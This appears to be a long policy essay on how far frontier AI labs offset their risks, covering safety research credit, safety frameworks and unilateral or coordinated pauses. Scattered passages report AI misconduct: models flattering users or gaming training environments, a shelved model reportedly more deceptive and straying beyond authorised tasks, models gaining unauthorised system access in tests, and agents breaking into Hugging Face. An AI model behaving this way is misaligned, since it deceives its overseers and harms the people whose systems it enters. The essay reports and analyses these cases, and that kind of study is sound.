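Frontier labs do some of the most widely cited safety research, and a lab can argue that this work makes up for the danger it adds by building powerful models. Consequential life cycle assessment includes a similar offset. In the first section's example, the heat from a power plant had net emissions of minus 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because the electricity made alongside it displaced power from a coal plant. By analogy, a lab that adds 3 points of risk and removes 4 points elsewhere through its research would have a total of minus 1.

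A lab's credit for safety research depends on what other researchers would have done without the lab, just as the plant's credit depended on whether its electricity displaced coal or wind. The analogy is weaker when it comes to adoption. Extra electricity displaces other electricity automatically because a grid has to balance supply and demand, whereas a safety technique does little outside the lab that invented it until another lab decides to use it.

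A lab that claims an offset therefore has to show that nobody else would have done the work as soon, that other labs adopt it, and that it lowers risk by more than any boost to capabilities raises it. The careless labs A and B from the earlier example show how these conditions interact. Together they pose a risk of 12% over ten years, or about 0.1 points a month. Suppose the careful lab C invents a training technique a year before anyone else would have, and the technique removes a fifth of the danger from any lab that uses it. It also makes models more useful, which may bring dangerous models forward, at a cost of 0.1 points for each month. (All these figures are invented.)

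| What happens | Change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A and B both adopt the technique | −0.24 |
| Only A adopts it | −0.04 |
| Both adopt it, and dangerous models arrive one month sooner | −0.14 |
| Both adopt it, and dangerous models arrive three months sooner | +0.06 |

If only A adopts the technique, the risk falls by only a sixth as much as if both A and B adopt it, because B still poses most of the same danger. C added 1 point of risk by joining the other two labs, so if each technique lowered the risk by 0.14 points, C would need about seven of them to offset its own presence.

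The credit belongs only in a consequential estimate. Subtracting it from C's attributional share would count it twice, because safer models at A and B have already made the total smaller.

### What a frontier position adds

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists the benefits it thinks it can provide by staying at the frontier: making safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, informing the public and governments about AI, and putting extra effort into uses such as medicine and education. It says it counts only its effects "beyond those of the industry as a whole", which is the right comparison for judging whether benefits offset risks.

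We can check how much these benefits depend on having frontier models by asking what Anthropic would lose if its models were six months behind the best.

Anthropic would lose some of its ability to make safeguards practical if its models were no longer among the most capable. It argues that after a safeguard is invented, somebody still has to find out how to run it cheaply in a company that faces competition. The argument is convincing for its filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Improving such a filter requires attackers who try to get past it and customers who complain when it blocks a harmless question. But a popular product can attract both without being the most capable. Much of Anthropic's other safety work could also continue. Petri and Bloom, two of the tools it lists, are open source, and researchers can study the inner workings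 of a model that is a few months old.

A lab six months behind would rarely be the first to discover a dangerous ability. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* suggests that Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, could be seen as applying Anthropic's founding idea that a safety-focused lab should be the first to encounter the worst dangers.

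OpenAI released a close rival to Mythos Preview 16 days later, so without Anthropic it would probably have been the first to face this decision, at about the same time. Anthropic's credit depends on how OpenAI would have handled it and on how long the defenders' head start remains useful. The security expert Alex Stamos told Platformer that, on an optimistic view, the pool of flaws to find and fix is huge but finite. In that case, even a short head start could do lasting good. On his pessimistic view, each new model will find kinds of flaws nobody had imagined, and defenders would need another head start every time.

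Other information depends on having many users or a good reputation. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude at work, and it could still do so if its model were popular but slightly out of date. Advising governments on export controls doesn't require a model. Anthropic thinks officials take it more seriously because its models are among the best. That is probably true, but the same success gives it a commercial interest in the advice.

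The beneficial uses depend least on Anthropic being at the frontier. Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, but a foundation could achieve much the same by paying for their subscriptions to another company's model. In one 28-day period, more than 10,000 scientists used Anthropic's tools for tasks such as searching scientific literature, but without Claude many would presumably have used a rival. A discovery in genomics also doesn't usually make an AI catastrophe less likely. It can count towards whether Anthropic does more good than harm overall, but it can't offset risk, just as a power plant can't offset its carbon emissions by creating jobs.

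Anthropic says that if the risks from its models rise, its argument may have to rely more on the benefits. How much it already has to rely on them is uncertain. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The risk could still be very low, but an outsider can't confidently subtract the benefits from it.

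Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, had a longer list of benefits, including Project Glasswing, support for state safety laws, and the company's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of these but points out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether they justify its work.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known safety technique that rivals have adopted is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI began developing the technique in 2017 and had applied it to language models by 2019. They expected most workable ways of controlling AI to rely on people judging its behaviour. The technique later helped turn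 OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT.

One of the leaders of the early work defended it in 2023, arguing that most machine learning researchers in 2017 had thought it impractical to train a model on expensive human judgements. According to this defence, once the basic method worked, safety researchers could study its failures in real models instead of arguing about them in theory. They could also build on it, for example by having AI systems help people judge answers that were too hard for them to check alone.

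The same researcher made what he called a wild guess at the downside of his work between 2017 and 2020. It might have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought other people would have developed the technique once it became commercially important, and that training on examples of good conversations would have produced a chatbot nearly as appealing.

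A critic replied that safety researchers had also justified this work by saying it might not happen without them. If others would soon have done it anyway, the benefit to safety is as doubtful as the harm from faster progress. But the early work could have helped safety without speeding up commercial progress if it was useful to safety researchers years before companies needed the technique for a product. Safety researchers would have gained those years, and companies would have had the technique in time anyway.

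The main disagreement was about ChatGPT. The critic estimated that its release had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and that human feedback accounted for at least half of its impact. The defender accepted that $10 billion was plausible if total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, and thought the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly into building advanced AI and because ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race. If human feedback accounted for half of that, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks.

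Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile to some users in early 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and argued that training with human feedback must therefore be what made a chatbot fit to sell. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since some earlier models trained without human feedback didn't repeat themselves as Bing did. Nobody in the argument knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence for either view.

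Researchers have since documented weaknesses in training models with human feedback. It rewards answers that people approve of, so a model can learn to flatter them or to produce work that only looks correct. Many researchers now treat it as one of several safeguards. Its wide use is therefore a poor measure of how much it reduced risk.

Training with human feedback clearly meets the condition that others adopt the work. Other companies had good reason to adopt it because it made their products better, but that is also why it may have sped up the AI race. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does little to speed up AI, but rivals have less reason to copy it because it costs money and annoys some biologists. The safety techniques that spread most easily may often be the ones that also advance capabilities the most.

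### What labs publish

Other labs can adopt a technique more easily if its inventor publishes it. Anthropic says it publishes most of its technical research on longer-term risks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five AI companies with six leading American universities. Google DeepMind's 969 papers on generative AI had 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than the universities. The paper also mentions a suggestion that Google DeepMind may be publishing less than it could for competitive reasons.

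Citations show that other researchers use the labs' work, but not how much later it would have appeared without the labs. Some of the labs' researchers would otherwise have worked at universities and might have published similar results there, though perhaps later and with less computing power. A lab's credit should exclude whatever its researchers would have done without it.

The labs may also have changed which problems people study. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked the topics of safety papers across the whole field, including universities. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers on understanding how models work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while the share on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The share on agent foundations, the most theoretical work, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

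*Whose Safety?* links the shift to the spread of large language models and chatbots. If theoretical work proves important, its decline should be weighed against the labs' contribution. But these figures are shares, and a smaller share of a much larger field could still mean more papers. The 2020 figures may also come from a very small sample, since 19 and 6 papers out of 34 would give 55.9% and 17.6%.

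### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic's other main claim to influence concerns safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top" in which rivals would compete to be safer. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said this had partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

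Copying is only one possible explanation. METR introduced the concept earlier in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The British government also asked leading companies for their safety policies in September, the month Anthropic published its own. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reports that six companies responded on 27 October. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes the nine areas the request covered. One was "responsible capability scaling", which includes deciding in advance which dangers would make a company slow down or pause.

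Without Anthropic, the other five companies would probably still have published policies that October, but those policies might have been vaguer. Anthropic showed that a company could commit to specific thresholds and stay in business, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's example. The evidence that Anthropic influenced what the frameworks contained therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it affected whether they existed.

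Government summits probably explain more of the later spread of frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies publicly promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies, and by December 2025 there were twelve. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

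Laws have since made the practice mandatory for many developers. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to supply one. A company that keeps its framework in 2026 may be doing so only because the law requires it.

Anthropic may still deserve credit for the laws. In an early version of its policy, it said it hoped the policy would become a prototype for other companies and inform regulators. Anthropic thinks the frameworks helped shape the legislation, as do Williams and Freund. Legislation can also reach companies that would never copy a rival voluntarily. Anthropic continues to push for it, and in June 2026 proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results (Anthropic, 2026). The effect of the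 original policy depends on what legislators would have done without it. They might have acted later or written stricter rules. Some critics fear that a lab with a reputation for safety makes the public less worried and so prevents stronger regulation.

The benefit also depends on what the frameworks contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

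Companies have therefore copied the idea of a framework much more than its strongest parts. Only Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for overseeing risk, and only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a formal management committee for it. OpenAI has a well-defined group that advises its leaders on safety, which most of the others lack. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company could be more or less careful than its document suggests.

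### One improvement, several claims

METR says it introduced the concept behind AI companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic says its policy encouraged others to adopt similar policies, and the British government says companies published theirs because a minister asked. All three accounts can be true, but if each party takes credit for the whole improvement, adding up their claims counts it three times.

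Consider a simpler case with invented figures. A foundation pays for research into a filter against AI-written fraud, a lab develops the filter, and a regulator makes every lab install it. The filter prevents 100 frauds a year, and would have prevented none if the funder, the lab or the regulator had stayed out. Each can truthfully claim to have made a difference of 100, so the claims sum to 300. (The Shapley value would give each a third of the 100.)

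These claims become misleading when the parties use them as offsets. Suppose the foundation also owns shares in a company whose product leads to 100 extra frauds a year, and the lab's own model leads to another 100. Both subtract the same 100 prevented frauds, and each reports a net total of zero. But there are 200 new frauds and only 100 prevented ones, so the world has 100 more a year than before.

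Claims can also sum to too little, as with Newton and Leibniz, if a second lab had an equally good filter ready.

To avoid double counting, the parties could assign credit in historical order. For the frameworks, Anthropic would count only what its example added to METR's proposal, and the British government would count only what its request added to both. But if the request had come before Anthropic's policy, Anthropic would get less credit for the same document.

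### Matching upward and downward

If a lab's example can raise its rivals' standards, it can presumably lower them too. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, though it kept the safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If Anthropic takes credit for frameworks that rivals adopted because of its example, it should also take responsibility for any promises they drop because of it.

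Some commitments had begun to weaken before then. By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues had found that some revisions made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification, and that several companies measured their risk against that of competitors. Commitments might therefore have weakened somewhat further whatever Anthropic did. California's law may add to the decline, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework and so has a reason to promise less.

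The new policy also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is similar. Williams and Freund want other companies to make the same pledge. It would spread improvements once somebody had made them, but if every lab relied on it, each could wait for another to go first.

Filters against biological weapons may be an example of safeguards spreading from one lab to others. Anthropic introduced its strictest filters in May 2025 and says some other companies have since built similar ones. Those companies may have copied Anthropic, but OpenAI's framework already required strong safeguards before OpenAI could release a model with dangerous biological abilities. OpenAI could have built its filters to meet its own rules.

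There is less evidence that labs match each other's restraint. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of the unreleased Model 2. One observer told Axios that if Anthropic didn't pause internally while others slowed down, it would probably be the first to reach human-level AI. OpenAI still launched Astra within weeks.

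## Pausing while other labs continue

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause alone if it had to. Williams and Freund quote its earlier commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The third version of the policy dropped that language. Anthropic's reason, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

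Anthropic claims that stopping could increase the harm, which is bolder than the usual excuse that somebody else would do the harm anyway. In the original three-lab example, closing the careful lab C lowers the risk from 13% to 12%. In the altered example, where C makes its rivals more careful, closing it raises the risk from 11% to 12%. Anthropic's argument works only if the company, like C in the altered example, lowers its rivals' risk by more than it adds.

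It rests on four assumptions:

1. The pause would outlast the lab's lead.
2. The labs that took over would have weaker safeguards.
3. The paused lab would lose influence that it couldn't exercise from further back.
4. Rivals would carry on at full speed, and no government would stop them.

The second claim has some support, since Anthropic's framework scored higher than any rival's in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. But if Anthropic paused, the next most advanced lab would take the lead, and that lab is not necessarily the least careful one. The third claim is doubtful for short pauses, because a lab six months behind could still do much of Anthropic's safety research.

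Even where all four hold, they show only that a lab shouldn't promise to pause in every case, not that it should never pause. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even when its policy didn't require it to.

### Pauses shorter and longer than the lead

Suppose the leading lab's nearest rival needs three months to reach the leader's present level. (The figures are invented.) If the leader stops and the rival keeps its speed, the results are as follows.

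| Length of the pause | How long the frontier stands still | The lab's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months | level |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months behind |

If the leading lab pauses alone, the frontier stops advancing for the length of the pause or of the lab's lead, whichever is shorter. The outcome Anthropic fears therefore begins only after the third month. A lab that is level with its rival can't delay the frontier by pausing alone.

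The rival's speed may change, however. If it attracts the leader's investors and staff and works 20% faster, it catches up in 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5 months. If it relied on the leader's discoveries and works 25% more slowly without them, it catches up in 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 months.

Real leads seem to be short. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei thinks the American labs are usually only a few months apart and China usually trails them by six to twelve months at most. Only 16 days separated the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview from the release of GPT-5.5. A lab also can't be sure how far ahead it is, because its rivals may have better models they haven't released.

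### Training, internal use and release

A lab can stop training new models, stop using a finished model for its own work, or stop releasing models to the public. These pauses limit different dangers.

| What the lab stops | What this holds back | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The dangers of the next model | Use and sale of existing models |
| Internal use of a new model | Sabotage by the model, and faster research with its help | Research with older models |
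| Release | Misuse by customers, and distillation by rivals | Research with the new model inside the lab |

A lab that pauses only its releases need not slow its research. Its research might even speed up if chips meant for customers become available to researchers. The lab loses sales straight away, whereas a lab that pauses training keeps selling its current models and falls behind later.

Labs' internal use of AI has become more important as AI has taken over more of their research. A lab that withholds a model from the public but uses it to help build its successor is still doing the work that makes people worry most about loss of control.

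### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic has replaced the general promise with some that depend on its competitors, and two of these can require a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the company defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would make it grow 81-fold. In July the company clarified that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

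| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |

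The first promise never requires a pause longer than the lead. If making the model safe takes a year and the lead is three months, Anthropic may resume after three months with the problem unsolved.

The second applies only if every relevant competitor is careful and can prove it. If, for illustration, four such competitors each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all four would do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

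Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one has weak safeguards or keeps them secret. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant". It decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguards, but says explicitly that this doesn't require any delay. For other situations, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

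### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, led the policy's rewrite. He has defended the change at length, speaking for himself.

He says a pause by one company was never a main goal of such policies. They were meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. METR's first proposal already allowed a company to continue if reckless rivals were racing ahead, as long as it openly said its work was no longer safe.

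The old promise would also soon have required more than Anthropic could do. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years, and the policy implied that by then it would have to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Anthropic made a similar point when it announced the change, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of such security is "currently not possible".

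He also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly pause, so the company was under great pressure to conclude that it hadn't, or that the safeguards were good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic reached unreasonable conclusions, but he felt the pressure. The unreachable goals also made planning harder, because staff had to choose between long shots and small improvements while hoping the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Work on protection against jailbreaks had gone better because that goal was difficult but possible.

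He next argues that a company might lose the ability to show that a risk is low years before it can show that the risk is high. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections against biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule requiring a company to stop once it can't show that the risk is low would make it stop long before it could persuade anyone else.

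Karnofsky thinks it could be right for a lab to pause alone in some circumstances, but he has little confidence that anybody can describe them well enough in advance to make a binding promise. He wanted to revise the policy early because abandoning the promise at the last moment would have looked worse.

The argument about distorted judgement is persuasive, but it also counts against the new policy. Anthropic must now delay if it has a clear lead, which gives it a motive to conclude that a rival is close behind. Williams and Freund saw a similar problem with keeping the old promise and relying on its escape clause, since Anthropic would have had a motive to argue that it was adding little risk. They concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than either relying on the escape clause or pausing and falling behind.

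### A promise that people had relied on

The critics' first complaint is that Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that people had acted on the promise and that breaking it makes future cooperation harder. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic and its staff used the promise to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation.

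There is good evidence that Anthropic's staff presented the promise as firm. Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, publicly told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, concedes that he and others gave too strong an impression and showed poor judgement.

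Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. He wants people to judge each revision by whether it improves the policy. He says companies will be afraid to admit mistakes if people treat any loosening as dishonourable.

From its second version on, the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards, but only if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross the threshold first.

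The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the promise quietly later. A consequential estimate should count the loss of trust as a harm. It would do the most harm in a coordinated slowdown, where each lab would have to believe the others' promises to stop.

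### Pausing as a signal

A pause might matter more as a signal to others than for the models it delays. Williams and Freund think pausing would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. They doubt that a published report admitting high risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they are less troubled by the change than some others.

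The altered three-lab example shows how likely the signal would need to be to work. If C pauses and nothing else changes, the risk rises from 11% to 12%. Suppose the pause has probability q of persuading governments to impose rules that halve the remaining risk, to 6%. The expected risk is then 12(1 − q) + 6q = 12 − 6q percent. Pausing lowers the risk if q is more than 1/6, or about 17%.

Karnofsky thought in February that a company that paused and raised the alarm would have a low chance of success. He thought it would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks a company that is winning makes a more credible advocate for a slowdown than one that has dropped out. A failed alarm could also lead people to ignore the next one.

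The reason for the pause would affect how people understood it. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop building larger models and campaign for a general pause, but he didn't want it to stop because of the old policy. He thought Anthropic would look like a company that had accidentally committed itself to stopping and now wanted to hold everyone else back. A pause that followed a frightening test result, with the evidence published, would be a better signal than one required by a rule from 2023.

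Such evidence has become easier to find since Karnofsky wrote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. In September he called for the industry to slow down. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, supported the call within hours, and that Washington then called it a hoax. The companies were friendlier than Karnofsky's argument would suggest, though Washington responded about as he expected. But Amodei published an essay without stopping any work, so the episode doesn't show how people would respond to a pause.

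People have since publicly debated whether labs should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues for stopping, on the grounds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. If this is a claim about consequences, it assumes that stopping would bring a delay, which a lab with no lead can't achieve without some influence on others. Karnofsky's predictions about rivals don't answer the claim if it is about duty, because a duty to stop doesn't depend on that assumption.

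### Waiting for somebody else to go first

If every lab adopted Anthropic's two conditional promises, a lab with a clear lead would have to stop until its model was safe or its lead was gone. If no lab had a clear lead, each would wait for strong evidence about the others' safeguards, and none would have to move first. The promises would help keep the labs careful once all of them were, but would do little to make them careful in the first place. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's change to leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and to encourage those that want to go ahead regardless.

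Karnofsky sees the promises as a statement of intentions and doesn't claim that they solve this problem. If Anthropic found strong assurance that its models were safe, he expects it would publish its evidence, or offer to share privately with competitors any evidence it couldn't publish. If other labs did the same, each would be under pressure to match the rest.

He also rejects the common view that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races although all would prefer that nobody did. He thinks some companies not far behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies would not follow a lab that paused first, though labs whose leaders say they want to slow down still might.

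A lab that is unwilling to stop alone could still announce how long it would stop if named rivals stopped too, and what evidence it would accept that they had. Each rival could then accept or refuse a definite offer, and a refusal would be better evidence than a guess about whether rivals would replace the work of a lab that stopped alone.

### What happened when labs held models back

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of the leading labs, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

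Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the withdrawal, but it can't have built the model in response. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only American lab under pressure to hold back. By Nolan's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, which contained nearly all of the withdrawal, and by about 47% in the third. Quarterly totals don't show how many customers moved to a rival during those weeks or how many came back.

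The withdrawal is poor evidence about a pause in development, because a lab can take a model off the market and still train the next one. Nineteen days is also too short for rivals to respond by building a data centre or training a new frontier model, and customers may put up with an older model if they expect the better one back. The government had imposed the withdrawal, so nobody could read it as a warning from Anthropic.

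That autumn, OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

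Rivals kept releasing models. Meta announced its most capable ones on 12 October, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and Google led one general index later that month. Both companies had presumably been working on their models long before OpenAI made its decision. Meanwhile, OpenAI's customers could use GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

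OpenAI therefore skipped a release and stayed among the leading labs, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes any restraint impossible. But its researchers produced a better model within weeks, so we can infer little from this about how far OpenAI would have fallen behind after six months without training.

Anthropic has also stopped parts of its development. In April it froze all changes for roughly a month to the environments in which its models learn by trial and error. It found problems in more than 10% of those environments, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Over the summer it suspended training in the riskier environments for several weeks, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy,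 and its product teams had paused work on most new features.

The company still had the top-ranked model in November, so these interruptions did it no obvious competitive harm. They may even have paid for themselves, because models trained in faulty environments learn to cheat. A lab has good commercial reasons to fix such environments whatever its rivals do. The decision is harder when a pause would make the world safer but only cost the lab money.

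### Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

If a lab can't sustain a long pause alone, the obvious remedy is for several to pause together. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called for this option in June 2026, but supported stopping only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to the same conditions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should AI companies pause frontier AI development to assess risk* (2026) quotes the company's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. The same argument appeared in February, but here it supports an agreement.

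Some researchers doubted the proposal's accompanying warning that AI might soon design its own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology calling it part of a "hype train". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* objects instead that Anthropic understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

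A total of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They said the world lacked the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they didn't ask for a pause. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who had defended the policy change in February.

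Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

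Evaluators bear on the problem of trust, because a lab that can check whether its rivals have stopped needn't rely on their word. The second step would lengthen the lead that matters. A single American lab may be a few months ahead of the next, but if all of them stopped together, the nearest competitors would be in China, six to twelve months behind by Amodei's estimate. (The tests of open-weight models described earlier suggest a smaller gap.)

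Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks researchers could use the time now, unlike in 2023, because today's models are capable enough to show them how training goes wrong. But his figures imply that the democracies alone could gain a year at most. Slowing to half speed instead of stopping would produce the same delay more gradually. Chinese labs would catch up in 12 to 24 months, and by then the frontier would be 6 to 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been. A longer delay would require export controls that slow Chinese labs, or an agreement with China.

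In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws to slow it. One would impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping then would be consistent with the company's argument about rivals only if a careful lab could no longer do any good by staying at the front.

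Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for the law, including all three kinds of pause, according to Parekh's summary. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it in research to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. It has put off the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss.

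Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can stop, the waits will add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Even that is an overestimate, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about as much time as Amodei says he wants. The difference between 84 days and 12 to 18 months is a rough measure of how much more delay Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

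Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. If every lab slowed equally, the leader would stay ahead, and Amodei says that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karnofsky is probably right that people take an offer to slow down more seriously when it comes from the leader. But the leader also has the most to gain from keeping the labs in their current order, which is a good reason for someone else to set the terms. A public agency could let labs with better safeguards resume sooner, whatever their place in the race.

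## Setting safeguards by comparison with competitors

If a lab keeps working because its rivals do, it still has to decide how strict its safeguards should be. Several companies have reserved the right to loosen their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. They reason that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a second source adds little harm.

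This argument is about competitor-relative risk, the risk a lab's model adds to that already posed by rivals' models. Absolute risk is the whole risk from a model or an industry, without subtracting the risk others pose. Companies usually call competitor-relative risk "marginal risk", but it differs from a marginal effect like that of one household's lights because releasing a frontier model is rarely a small change.

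### What the frameworks allow

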